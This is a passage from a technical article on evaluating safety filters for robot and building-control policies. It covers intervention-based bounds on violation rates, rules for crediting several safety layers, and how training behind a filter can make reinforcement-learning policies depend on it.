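| Filter intervened | 15 | 45 | 60 |
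| Filter never intervened | 0 | 440 | 440 |

The estimate for the policy alone is 15/500 = 3%. The other 440 episodes need no branch because the filter never intervened in them, so they already serve as unfiltered episodes. The evaluator gets the equivalent of 500 unfiltered runs by simulating only the ends of 60. The table also shows that 45 of the filter's 60 first interventions, or 75%, were unnecessary on this run.

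All of these are proportions from a limited sample. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, a standard method that also works for small counts.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations with the filter on | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0 to 0.8% |
| Upper bound for the policy alone | 60 of 500 | 12% | 9.4 to 15.1% |
| Estimate for the policy alone, from branches | 15 of 500 | 3% | 1.8 to 4.9% |
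| First interventions that prevented a violation | 15 of 60 | 25% | 15.8 to 37.2% |

A cautious reader would therefore put the bound at about 15% instead of 12%. The intervals are calculated as if the episodes were independent. If many share a layout or a starting position, the evaluator should resample whole layouts, as with paired episodes.

Running several branches from each first intervention can narrow the interval around the 3%, but only if what happens after the intervention is partly random. With one branch each, the standard error is 0.76 percentage points. If each of the 60 situations had a 25% chance of leading to a violation, unlimited branches would lower the standard error to 0.36 points. If 15 situations always led to a violation and 45 never did, more branches would not lower it, but more episodes would.

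Sometimes the simulator cannot restore every state. Suppose 40 of the 60 branches run and 10 of those 40 contain a violation. Before sampling error, the violation rate is between 10/500 (2%), if all 20 missing branches are safe, and 30/500 (6%), if they all contain violations.

If the filter is imperfect, the first term can be nonzero. Suppose 5 of the 440 episodes without interventions and 4 of the 60 episodes with interventions contain a violation. The simple bound is then 9/500 + 60/500 = 13.8%, and the tighter one is 5/500 + 60/500 = 13%.

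### When the bound is loose and what it assumes

The bound exceeds the true risk by the share of episodes in which the filter intervened but the policy alone would have caused no violation. In the example, this is 45/500, or 9 percentage points. If the filter intervenes in every episode, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because every policy's risk is at most 100%.

This can happen even if interventions are rare. Thumm and colleagues' arm could take up to 400 steps in an episode, so an intervention rate of 0.25% of steps would average one per full-length episode. If the interventions were spread independently over the steps, 63% of full-length episodes would contain at least one. If they came in long runs, the share could be far smaller, and if each episode had exactly one, it would be 100%. The share of steps changed therefore does not determine the bound, and papers that report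 only this share leave out the share of episodes with at least one intervention, which a reader would need.

The derivation requires the two runs to be identical until the first intervention. The policy, its random choices, the starting situations and all remaining layers must follow the same distribution. A filter that delays the control loop breaks this condition from the first step, even if it never changes an action. So does a filter that makes small unlogged changes. Blending and continuous masking alter almost every action, so the first intervention usually comes at the beginning and the bound is uninformative.

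Every layer the evaluator imagines removing must count toward I. If the log covers the safety filter but not the rate limiter, the bound applies to the policy with the rate limiter still in place. The evaluator must also detect violations reliably and use the same episode length for both terms. A bound from 20-second episodes does not apply to a robot that works for an hour.

Finally, the bound limits the probability of any violation, not the total cost. Wagener and colleagues assume that an unsafe state ends the episode, so each episode has at most one violation. If violations can accumulate, every episode with an intervention might have the largest possible cost. In the example, if that maximum is 200 points and episodes without interventions have no cost, the average cost is at most 0.12 × 200 = 24 points. The evaluator would get a far better figure by adding up the cost along each branch.

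### Interventions after the first

Suppose the 60 episodes with interventions contain 300 interventions in total. In each episode, the policy reached the state of the first intervention by itself, but the filter helped bring about the states in which the other 240 interventions occurred. Wagener and colleagues' training method reflects this difference by using the data from each episode only up to the first intervention.

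Later interventions can make the policy look more dangerous than it is. In the wall example, projection keeps the robot at the limit, so one persistent error is logged at every step. A correction can also move a robot into unfamiliar surroundings, where a competent policy starts to make mistakes, as happened with the VLA policies in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They point out that the states a filtered robot visits depend on the policy, the filter and the environment. The count of later interventions therefore depends on all three.

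A log of interventions can also make the policy look safer than it is. In the earlier example of the box, the log has a single entry for a policy that would have spent 40 steps in the forbidden zone.

In some systems, the policy's inputs include whether the filter has acted. Haroon and colleagues' controllers receive an input that is 1 if the filter was active at the previous step. Without a filter this input would always be 0, so a policy running alone might never propose the actions it proposes just after an intervention.

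The 240 later interventions are not independent evidence either. They come from at most 60 independent episodes, and many result from the same few pushes or detours. An interval that treats all 300 interventions as separate observations would therefore be much too narrow.

An evaluator can still use the later interventions by reporting them separately. In the example, there are four later interventions for every first one. This might happen because the policy keeps pushing against the limit, because a projection filter holds the robot there, or because the first correction leaves the policy in unfamiliar states. The correction sizes and saved states can help distinguish these causes. Steady corrections in one direction suggest pushing, while corrections that change direction as the robot drifts from its usual path suggest unfamiliar states.

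## Which layer gets the credit when several could have prevented a violation?

Suppose a policy commands a hard push against a shelf post. The safety filter shortens the move, and the hand stops before it touches anything. Without the filter, the hand would have hit the post, but a force limit in the low-level controller would have kept the contact below the permitted 50 N. The robot breaks the limit only when both layers are off, so an evaluator who switches off one layer at a time sees no violation and might wrongly conclude that neither layer matters.

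Only the filter gets credit in the intervention log, because it comes first in the stack and its correction leaves the controller nothing to limit. Several rules exist for dividing the credit in such cases, and they can divide it very differently for the same test results.

### One set of results, three rules

Suppose an evaluator runs a policy on the same 100 episodes in four configurations.

| Layers switched on | Episodes with a violation |
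|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Filter only | 2 |
| Controller limit only | 5 |
| Both | 1 |

Together the layers prevent 19 violations. Credit by order means adding the layers one at a time and crediting each with the drop in violations that follows. If the filter comes first, it gets credit for 20 − 2 = 18 violations and the limit gets 2 − 1 = 1. If the limit comes first, it gets 15 and the filter gets 4.

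Credit by removal takes one layer out of the complete stack and counts the added violations. Removing the filter raises violations from 1 to 5, so the filter's credit is 4. Removing the limit raises them from 1 to 2, so the limit's credit is 1.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of how team members should divide what they earn together. It averages each layer's credit over all possible orders. The filter gets (18 + 4)/2 = 11, and the limit gets (1 + 15)/2 = 8.

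| Rule | Filter | Limit | Sum | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, filter first | 18 | 1 | 19 | What does the limit add to a robot that already has the filter? |
| Order, limit first | 4 | 15 | 19 | What does the filter add to a robot that already has the limit? |
| Removal | 4 | 1 | 5 | How many more violations follow if this layer alone is missing? |
| Shapley value | 11 | 8 | 19 | What is an even-handed division if no order has priority? |

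An engineer deciding whether to remove one layer needs the removal figure, but it is misleading for a decision about removing both. Removing both layers, whose credits are 4 and 1, would add 19 violations per 100 episodes, not the 5 obtained by summing the credits. The figure also assumes that the remaining layer still works, which may not be true if a single fault can disable both.

The 14 violations missing from the removal total are mostly ones that either layer would have prevented by itself. The exact number needs paired episodes. If neither layer ever makes a safe episode unsafe, the totals are consistent with two breakdowns of the 20 unsafe episodes:

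| What would prevent the violation | Breakdown 1 | Breakdown 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the filter | 4 | 3 |
| Only the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 14 | 15 |
| Only both together | 0 | 1 |
| Neither, even together | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 11 and 8 in both cases, because the rule splits the third and fourth rows equally. That equal split is a convention. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which applies the rule to groups of agents, derives it from three requirements that only the Shapley value meets: the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, and a member whose contributions grow must not get less. These requirements are sensible for sharing blame or money, but no physical fact about the robot gives the filter half the credit for a redundant prevention. The figure of 11 also does not predict the effect of any particular change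 to the stack. The four violation rates are more useful than any division of them, and a reader who has them can apply whichever rule suits the decision.

### Which layer prevented a particular violation?

The rules above divide a total, but after a near miss people usually want to know what prevented that one accident. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls causation redundant when two potential causes are present and either would have been enough. Sometimes one of them causes the outcome and the other is only a backup. In the push against the shelf post, the filter acted and the limit was the backup. The simplest test of causation, whether the outcome would have been different without the filter, gives the wrong answer here because the limit would have prevented the violation anyway.

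In symmetrical cases, neither candidate has a better claim to the credit. For instance, two limits in the same controller might each cut a command by enough to prevent the violation in the same cycle. Lewis finds it unclear what to say about these cases and sets them aside. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause.

Lewis also discusses a case of prevention in which a fielder catches a ball that was flying toward a high, sturdy wall with a window behind it. Lewis reports mixed feelings about whether the fielder kept the window from breaking, and takes up a suggestion by the philosopher John Collins that the answer depends on how far-fetched it seems for the ball to get past the wall. For a robot, an evaluator can measure how often violations get past the layer that corresponds to the wall. In the example with 100 episodes,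 that layer is the controller limit, which alone stops 15 of the 20 violations and lets the other 5 through.

One way to identify the filter as the cause is to assume that, without it, the backup limit would still have stayed idle, as it actually did. The push would then have exceeded 50 N. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) explains this method and some of its difficulties. In one of its examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. It would be odd to say that the bodyguard prevented a death. A filter does the same when it intervenes in one of the 80 episodes that would have been safe without any layers, so those interventions should earn no credit, however many the log contains.

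*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) applies the method to robots, but to faults inside a policy instead of layers after it. It measures a component's degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k counts the component itself plus the fewest others that must be changed or held fixed before the outcome depends on it. A cause without a backup has a responsibility of 1, a cause with one backup has 1/2, and a cause with ten has 1/11.

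For the shelf post, each layer's responsibility depends on how the evaluator describes the layers. If the variables are whether each layer changed the action, as in an intervention log, the filter has a responsibility of 1/2 and the idle limit has none. If they are whether each layer was switched on, as in a test that switches layers off, both get 1/2, because the violation returns only when both are off. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the same episode without either being wrong.

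Ko's example also shows how a backup cause can hide another cause when the robot keeps reacting. A simulated robot drives at 1 metre per second toward a person 2 metres away. One component of its policy detects the person and would brake, a second suppresses the braking, and a third accelerates whenever the robot is below its target speed. The robot comes within the forbidden 0.3 metres after 1.7 seconds. Removing the suppressor only delays the breach to 3.3 seconds, because the third component works against the brakes and holds the robot at 0.5 metres per second. The robot stays clear of the person only if the third component also stays idle. Ko warns that holding a component idle in a test can force combinations the policy would never produce, such as a slowed robot that does not try to speed up again. The test's conclusions become weaker the further the imagined run is from the real one.

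### Two layers tested alone and together

Few robotics papers publish results for all four configurations. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives enough data to fill in the table for one pair of layers. The first layer, Safe-Guard, is a small network that takes as input the policy's planned chunk of actions and a predicted image of its outcome, and replaces risky chunks with a short retreat. The second is an analytic safety layer. The counts below are hazardous trials out of 400 in simulation, with the same random seeds. The first two follow from published rates of 27.0% and 10.8%.

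| Layers switched on | Hazardous trials |
|---|---|
| Neither | 108 |
| Safe-Guard only | 43 |
| Analytic layer only | 60 |
| Both | 36 |

The two layers together prevent 72 hazardous trials. Safe-Guard gets credit for 65 of them if it is counted first and 24 if it is counted second, while the analytic layer gets credit for 48 or 7. The Shapley values, which average over the two orders, are 44.5 for Safe-Guard and 27.5 for the analytic layer. Credit by removal is 24 for Safe-Guard and 7 for the analytic layer, which accounts for only 31 of the 72 trials.

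Safe-Guard does better under all of these rules, provided both layers get the same position in the order. But Shan and colleagues re-tuned the thresholds between configurations, so the Safe-Guard that ran alone was not quite the same layer as the one that ran with the analytic layer. Some of the difference between 65 and 24 may come from the new threshold rather than the overlap. A test of credit should keep every setting fixed, even if that makes some configurations perform worse than they could.

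Agarwal and Raghunathan had a similar problem when they compared their filter, which corrects the policy's hand movements, with one that corrects joint torques. The torque-level filter had a higher collision rate in all six of their conditions, by 8.2 to 36.7 percentage points. They warn that this doesn't show torque-level filtering is less protective, because the two filters used different shapes to enclose the robot. When they also enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a closely fitted ellipsoid in one condition, the torque-level filter's collision rate was 25.8%, which was not significantly different from that of their own system. The credit a layer gets depends on its geometry and thresholds, and may not apply to the same type of layer with other settings.

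### Credit by order in practice

Robotics papers often add components in sequence and report the result after each addition. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot, starting with a gate that blocks risky actions, then adding a recovery routine and then further training of the policy. The collision rate falls each time. The final experiments remove a few smaller parts. The gain from the extra training was therefore measured on a robot that already had the gate and the recovery routine. The same training might reduce collisions much more on a robot with neither.

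Sometimes one layer depends on another, which justifies a particular order. For example, the recovery routine in *CoFreeVLA* returns blocked episodes to a workable path, so it has no effect without a gate to block them. When no such dependence exists, the order is arbitrary, yet it changes how much credit each layer gets. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasts of loan losses, where analysts replace one component model at a time, and uses the Shapley value to avoid choosing an order.

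Order-based rules are also common for assigning blame. *NovaPlan* (2026), a system that plans robot motions from generated video, attributes each failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot use. If a distorted depth estimate leads to an unusable object track, *NovaPlan* attributes the failure to the depth estimate. This rule takes little work to apply and gives engineers a place to start, but it doesn't show that the action would have succeeded with a correct depth estimate.

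*Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds the earliest failure in a stack of tools, skills, handoffs and checks, and proposes a repair. The software then runs the old and repaired versions from identical starting states and keeps the repair only if it passes. An evaluator can treat an intervention log similarly, taking the first layer that acted as a good candidate for credit and testing that choice by rerunning the robot from the same starting state without that layer.

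### How many tests each rule needs

With n layers, credit by removal and credit by a single order each require n + 1 configurations. Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ combinations of layers.

| Layers | Configurations for removal or one order | Configurations for Shapley | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

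The stack described at the start has six kinds of protective layer. At 200 episodes per configuration, removing one layer at a time takes 1,400 episodes and computing Shapley values takes 12,800. If this is too many, the evaluator can average over a few dozen random orders of the layers, or treat several layers as one. Combining the rate limiter and the torque limit, for example, halves the number of configurations needed for Shapley values.

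Estimating credit also takes many episodes when violations are rare. Suppose the rates in the first example came from 100 independent episodes per configuration. Each Shapley value would then have a standard error of about 2.4. The difference between 11 and 8 would have a standard error of about 2.6, so the evaluator could not tell which layer deserved more credit. For two layers, this difference always equals the difference between their violation counts when each runs alone, here 5 − 2. If only the ranking matters, the evaluator can therefore run all the episodes in those two configurations.

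Some layers have no natural "off" setting. A robot cannot run without a low-level controller, so an evaluator who wants to credit a soft controller has to compare it with a stiffer one, and the credit depends on how stiff the replacement is. Raising the torque limit beyond what the motor can deliver is possible in simulation but not on a physical arm. Evaluators who publish a credit should state what replaced each layer they removed.

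### Wang's measurements on heating controllers

Wang takes a cheaper approach and measures how far each layer moves the action. In this study of simulated buildings, the action passes first through a barrier-function filter, which tries to keep the predicted room temperature in the comfort band. It then passes through a runtime guard, which keeps it close to logged safe actions and rules out combinations of settings that make no physical sense. At each step, the protocol records V_pre and V_post, the one-step predictions introduced earlier for the raw and the executed action, which here look 15 minutes ahead. If a⁽¹⁾ is the action between the two layers, it also records how much each layer corrects:

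c_barrier = ‖a⁽¹⁾ − a‖

c_guard = ‖ã − a⁽¹⁾‖

c_total = c_barrier + c_guard

Wang tested a rule-based controller and six learned policies. Three are clones, which imitate logged safe actions. The other three are "intervention-aware", meaning their training also limits how much the barrier filter has to correct them. Each group of three consists of a large neural network with about 6,900 parameters, a small one with about 400, and a model built around a quantum circuit, also with about 400. Wang ran each method for 60 one-day episodes, covering two buildings, two heating periods, three electricity-price profiles and five random seeds. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

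| Method | V_pre | V_post | Barrier correction | Guard correction | Total | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.516 | 0% |
| Large network, clone | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 | 0.590 | 85% |
| Large network, aware | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.229 | 61% |
| Small network, clone | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.340 | 0.469 | 72% |
| Small network, aware | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.121 | 0.138 | 0.259 | 53% |
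| Quantum, clone | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.189 | 0.329 | 57% |
| Quantum, aware | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.138 | 0.123 | 0.261 | 47% |

The case for logging the layers separately is convincing. The guard made 85% of the corrections to the large clone, so attributing the total to the barrier filter would greatly overstate the filter's share. Wang also points out that a policy can lower its total just by staying inside the guard's range, so a lower total doesn't show that the policy has learned what the barrier filter enforces.

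### Do the figures show who earned the safety?

Wang's main concern is that a filter can hide an unsafe policy. The rule-based controller is an example, since the layers cut its predicted violation from 0.736 to 0.302. But for all six learned policies, the predicted violation was higher after the layers than before them. For the intervention-aware quantum policy, it rose sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.305. At least as the protocol measures safety, the layers did not make the learned policies' actions safer.

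One possible reason is that the guard's purpose is to keep actions close to logged ones, so it may undo the barrier filter's temperature correction. Another is that the model underestimates the discomfort that raw actions would cause, particularly actions unlike its data. The intervention-aware policies have a further advantage on V_pre, because they are rewarded in training for actions that the model predicts will be comfortable, and Wang's formulas use the same model to compute V_pre. A room also warms and cools slowly, so a prediction 15 minutes ahead misses much of the effect of a bad heating decision. There is some reason to trust the post-filter figures more, because the discomfort Wang reports for the simulated buildings follows V_post closely. That discomfort ranges from 0.100 to 0.591 kelvin across the learned policies, while V_pre is low for all of them.

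A third prediction, computed like V_pre but for the action between the layers, would help to separate these explanations:

V_mid = max(0, −h(f(s, a⁽¹⁾)))

In stack order, the barrier filter's credit would be V_pre − V_mid and the guard's would be V_mid − V_post. Computing this split would take one more call to the model at each step. The sizes of the corrections can't replace it. The guard moved the large clone's actions by 0.504 and the large intervention-aware policy's by only 0.140, but predicted violation across both layers rose by 0.015 for the clone and by 0.131 for the intervention-aware policy.

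Adding the two corrections can also overstate how much the layers changed the action. Suppose the policy sets a heating valve to 0.8, the barrier filter lowers it to 0.5 and the guard raises it to 0.7. The total correction is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, but the executed action differs from the raw one by only 0.1. A lower total could mean that the layers oppose each other less, even if the policy needs as much net correction as before. Logging the net correction ‖ã − a‖ as well would show whether this is the case.

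Intervention-aware training lowered the quantum policy's total correction by 0.068. Nearly all of the drop was in the guard's correction, which fell from 0.189 to 0.123, while the barrier filter's fell only from 0.140 to 0.138. Given Wang's warning, this is weak evidence that the policy learned the barrier condition. The drop in V_pre mentioned earlier, 0.0055 (95% interval 0.0042 to 0.0068), is statistically clear but small, at about 11%. Wang also says this policy has the lowest reliance of the learned policies, but the table contains two lower totals, 0.229 and 0.259.

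Wang reports that, at equal size, the intervention-aware quantum policy was safer and more comfortable than the intervention-aware small network. But the small clone, with about the same number of parameters, did better than both, with a V_pre of 0.029 and a V_post of 0.050, though with more correction and higher energy use.

### What happened without the guard

The strongest evidence comes from running policies with the guard switched off. The gap in V_pre between the intervention-aware quantum policy and its clone grew to 0.333. The gap in their barrier corrections also grew, from 0.002 to 0.184, which supports the claim that training changed the policy and not only its agreement with the guard.

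In the same test, the guard-on figures poorly predicted what happened without the guard. The large intervention-aware network had the lowest V_pre of any policy with the guard on, and the layers corrected it the least. When the guard was removed, the network chose physically absurd combinations of settings, and its energy use rose from 586 kWh to 2.6 million kWh. Wang attributes this to the policy exploiting errors in the learned energy model used in its training objective.

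Only the guard was off in the test that Wang describes as a run "with the protective layers removed". The barrier filter still corrected every action and helped determine which temperatures the building reached, so the results concern the policy together with the barrier filter. The test also had fewer episodes than the main table suggests. At 60 per method, the 300 guard-off episodes cover five of the seven methods, so the claim that the quantum policy remained the safest learned policy may not extend to all six learned policies.

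Wang ran two of the four configurations, both layers together and the barrier filter alone. These are enough to credit the guard by removal, but not to calculate the Shapley value or the violations the policy would cause by itself, because nobody ran the guard alone or the policy with neither layer. Running those two configurations would take 120 more simulated episodes per policy.

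## Does training behind a filter produce a policy that needs it?

Sometimes it does. If a filter repairs unsafe actions during training and the reward depends only on the outcome, nothing teaches the policy to avoid those actions, and it may fail without the filter. Experiments with simulated spacecraft and drones have produced policies like this, as well as policies that do their task equally well without the filter but break constraints it would have enforced.

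### Different proposals, same reward

Suppose a robot arm is close to a shelf, and a projection filter shortens any forward move over 2 cm to 2 cm. The reward is one point per centimetre of progress. The last column shows this reward minus a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the correction size.

| Proposed move (cm) | Executed move (cm) | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
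| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | −30.4 |

Without the penalty, a proposal of 20 cm earns as much as one of 2 cm, although it would hit the shelf on an unfiltered robot. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Many learning algorithms train a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. They then shift the policy's actions in whichever direction Q increases. If the filter maps several unsafe actions to the same permitted action ã, they all lead to the same next state and reward, so for each of them

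Q(s, a) = Q(s, ã)

The critic is flat across these actions, so it gives no direction back toward the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with one state of a simulated quadrotor, in which the best action was also safe. After 50 updates, the policy trained without a filter had reached that action, while the policy trained with the filter as part of the environment was still proposing an unsafe one. They add that a critic with errors may not be completely flat, which can make the problem milder in practice.

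With random exploration, a policy can even get more reward by aiming past the limit. Suppose the arm's proposed moves scatter around the intended move with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the policy aims for exactly the 2 cm limit, half of its proposals fall short and the filter clips the rest to 2 cm, so the average executed move is 1.8 cm. If it aims for 3 cm, the average is almost exactly 2 cm, which earns more reward.

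A filter also restricts what the policy experiences. A robot that trains behind a good filter rarely enters an unsafe state, so its policy gets little practice getting out of one. Without the filter, a single mistake can put the robot in a state that its policy rarely encountered in training.

### Clipping and the lost signal

Ordinary clipping has the same effect as a projection filter. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, write the value of a one-dimensional action that the environment clips to the range from α to β as

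Q(s, a) = Q(s, α) if a ≤ α

Q(s, a) = Q(s, β) if a ≥ β

Between the limits, Q still depends on the action a. A deterministic policy gets no learning signal from an accurate critic in states where its action is beyond a limit. A policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution still gets a signal, because some samples land inside the limits and show whether the reward is higher there. The usual estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, therefore remains correct on average but is noisier than necessary.

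Informative samples can also become extremely rare. With an upper limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy centred on 2 draws 2.3% of its samples from below the limit, and one centred on 4 draws about one in a billion. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the slow learning that results and proposes a method that increases the policy's randomness when the critic is flat.

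Fujita and Maeda reduce the noise by treating all outputs beyond a limit as one action, whose probability is the total probability of exceeding the limit. This helps the policy learn which executed action is best, but it does not teach the policy to stay inside the limits, because outputs just past a limit and far past it count as the same action. A policy can therefore train well and still need the clipping. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to pass the output through a function such as tanh that keeps it between −1 and 1. Clipping is then unnecessary, though the robot may still need a safety filter.

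### Which action goes into the training data

The options for what to store when a filter changes an action, listed earlier, teach the policy different things.

| Stored for learning | What the policy can learn from it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw action, with the actual outcome | How well a proposal works behind this filter | Action aliasing |
| Raw action, actual outcome and a penalty | That corrections are undesirable | Someone has to choose the size of the penalty |
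| Executed action, with the actual outcome | How well the executed action works | Biased updates in on-policy algorithms |
| Both, with a predicted outcome for the raw action | What the unsafe action would have done | Needs a model of the robot |

The third option is risky for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose the stored actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) say in *Safety Filtering While Training* that these algorithms must store the raw action. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can use either the raw or the filtered action, because they can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

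In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested the first three options. In one task, the policy had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright for 200 steps, with a maximum return (total reward) of 1000. When PPO stored the executed action, the finished policies had an average return of 851 with the filter, which intervened 28 times per episode. Without the filter, their average return was 307, and they lasted an average of 65 steps before breaking the constraint. PPO policies that stored the raw action scored about 988 with or without the filter. SAC scored about 985 in both cases, even when it stored the executed action. The choice of stored action alone can therefore make a policy rely on the filter in a task where it otherwise would not.

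### Spacecraft docking with and without the filter

The pendulum was the simplest of three tasks in this study, the first large test of reliance. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and evaluated them over 100 episodes with and without the filter. In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit is about 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

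The paper calls a policy dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter. The results below are for PPO with a filter that switches to a backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
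| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The finished pendulum policies in this table never triggered the filter, so they did not depend on it. Their task already rewards staying upright, which the constraint also requires. In 2D docking, dependence on the filter varied between policies that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training behind a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that penalizing interventions reduces that risk.

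A drop from 92% to 34% does not show that training caused the dependence, because a filter can also help a policy that never trained with it. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can only arise in policies trained with a filter. But policies that trained without one succeeded in 73% of episodes with the same filter and 27% without it, so they also meet the definition of dependence. The effect of training is the extra drop:

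extra drop = (drop for policies trained behind the filter) − (drop for policies trained without it)

The study's appendix has data for all four filters in 2D docking. Two replace a rejected action and two project it. The explicit filters use a safe set that engineers defined in advance, while the implicit ones simulate a backup controller to decide whether a state is safe. The table covers PPO policies without a penalty, and each arrow goes from success with the filter to success without it. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

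| Filter | Trained without filter | Trained behind filter | Extra drop (points) | Unfiltered steps in violation: trained without → behind filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit replacement | 60% → 47% | 85% → 83% | −10 | 51% → 67% |
| Implicit replacement | 73% → 27% | 92% → 34% | 11 | 45% → 84% |
| Explicit projection | 61% → 37% | 96% → 23% | 49 | 44% → 92% |
| Implicit projection | 49% → 20% | 96% → 19% | 48 | 37% → 93% |

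The four groups of policies that neither trained nor ran with a filter had nominally the same training and test, yet their success rates were 47%, 27%, 37% and 20%. The best-known example's extra drop of 11 points is well within this variation. The two projection filters had much larger extra drops, which are harder to attribute to chance.

Most of the extra drop under projection came from better results with the filter on. Policies trained under projection docked in 96% of filtered episodes, compared with 61% and 49% for those trained without a filter. With the filter off, one projection-trained group docked less often than its comparison group and the other about as often. Both had learned to fly fast and rely on the filter to slow them down, and they broke a speed limit on more than 90% of their unfiltered steps, about twice the share for policies trained without a filter.

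The filters did not prevent every violation, which complicates the comparison. With three of the four, the policies trained behind the filter had an average return between −17 and −23 even with the filter on. Penalties for interventions account for at most 0.3 points of that, and a failed episode subtracts only 1 point, so most of the rest must be penalties for exceeding the speed limit. One of the filters in 3D docking had a different fault. It intervened at every step and reduced success from 80% to 3% for policies that could dock without it.

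Hamilton and colleagues found less dependence on the filter with SAC than with PPO, but the SAC policies docked in at most 6% of 2D episodes, so their success rates had almost no room to fall.

### A drone that scored 212.6 or 11.2

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues provide a clearer case of reliance that training created. They used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie drone to follow a figure-eight path, with a predictive filter enforcing limits on position, speed and tilt. If d is the drone's distance from its reference point in metres, the reward per step during filtered training was

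r = exp(−2d²) − α‖a − ã‖²

where the weight α sets how strongly the reward penalises corrections. The evaluation left out the penalty, so 250 steps could earn at most 250 points. Each variant had five training runs, and the evaluation used 100 starting positions. The ± values show the spread of results.

| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | None | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
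| Without filter | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Behind filter | α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Behind filter | α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Behind filter | α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Behind filter | α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

A drone would earn a return of 11.2 by staying about 1.25 metres from its reference point throughout the flight. Policies trained without the filter did better when flown without it, so the difficulty of unfiltered flight alone cannot explain the collapse at low α. Limited experience of constraint violations may explain part of it, since drones trained behind the filter broke a constraint on only 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67 to 83% for those trained without it. However, filtered training also began every episode in a state that the filter had certified as safe, so filtering actions was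 not the only difference.

The return with the filter was highest at α = 1, where the policy was still highly reliant on it. A team that tuned α only on filtered flights might therefore choose a policy that can barely fly without the filter. Moving to α = 10 lowers the return with the filter by 3.4 points, which is small compared with the spread, and raises the return without it by about 180 points. However, the unfiltered returns at α = 10 have a spread of 50 and cannot exceed 250, so some of those flights must have scored far below the average.

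Every variant in the table broke constraints when it flew without the filter, although higher penalties reduced the number of violations. This is partly because the permitted region is 5% smaller than the reference path. Along its longest axis, the path reaches 2 metres from the centre, but the limit is 1.9. If the drone's motion along that axis is a sine wave, the drone also needs a peak speed of about 2.5 metres per second, but the limit is 2. A drone that tracks the path perfectly must therefore break the constraints, so the number of unfiltered violations reflects this conflict as well as any reliance on the filter.

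Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not regard reliance on the filter as a problem as long as the filter stays on. They also tested the trained policies on a physical drone, but they report no returns for the drone without the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training need not lower final performance, but this result also concerns the filtered robot.

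### When reliance forms

Training behind a filter can also make a policy's own proposals safer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because they experience the consequences in training. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy and a filter together. When the policy no longer trained on the filtered system, it did not adapt to the filter and its return fell. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to learn a good filter.

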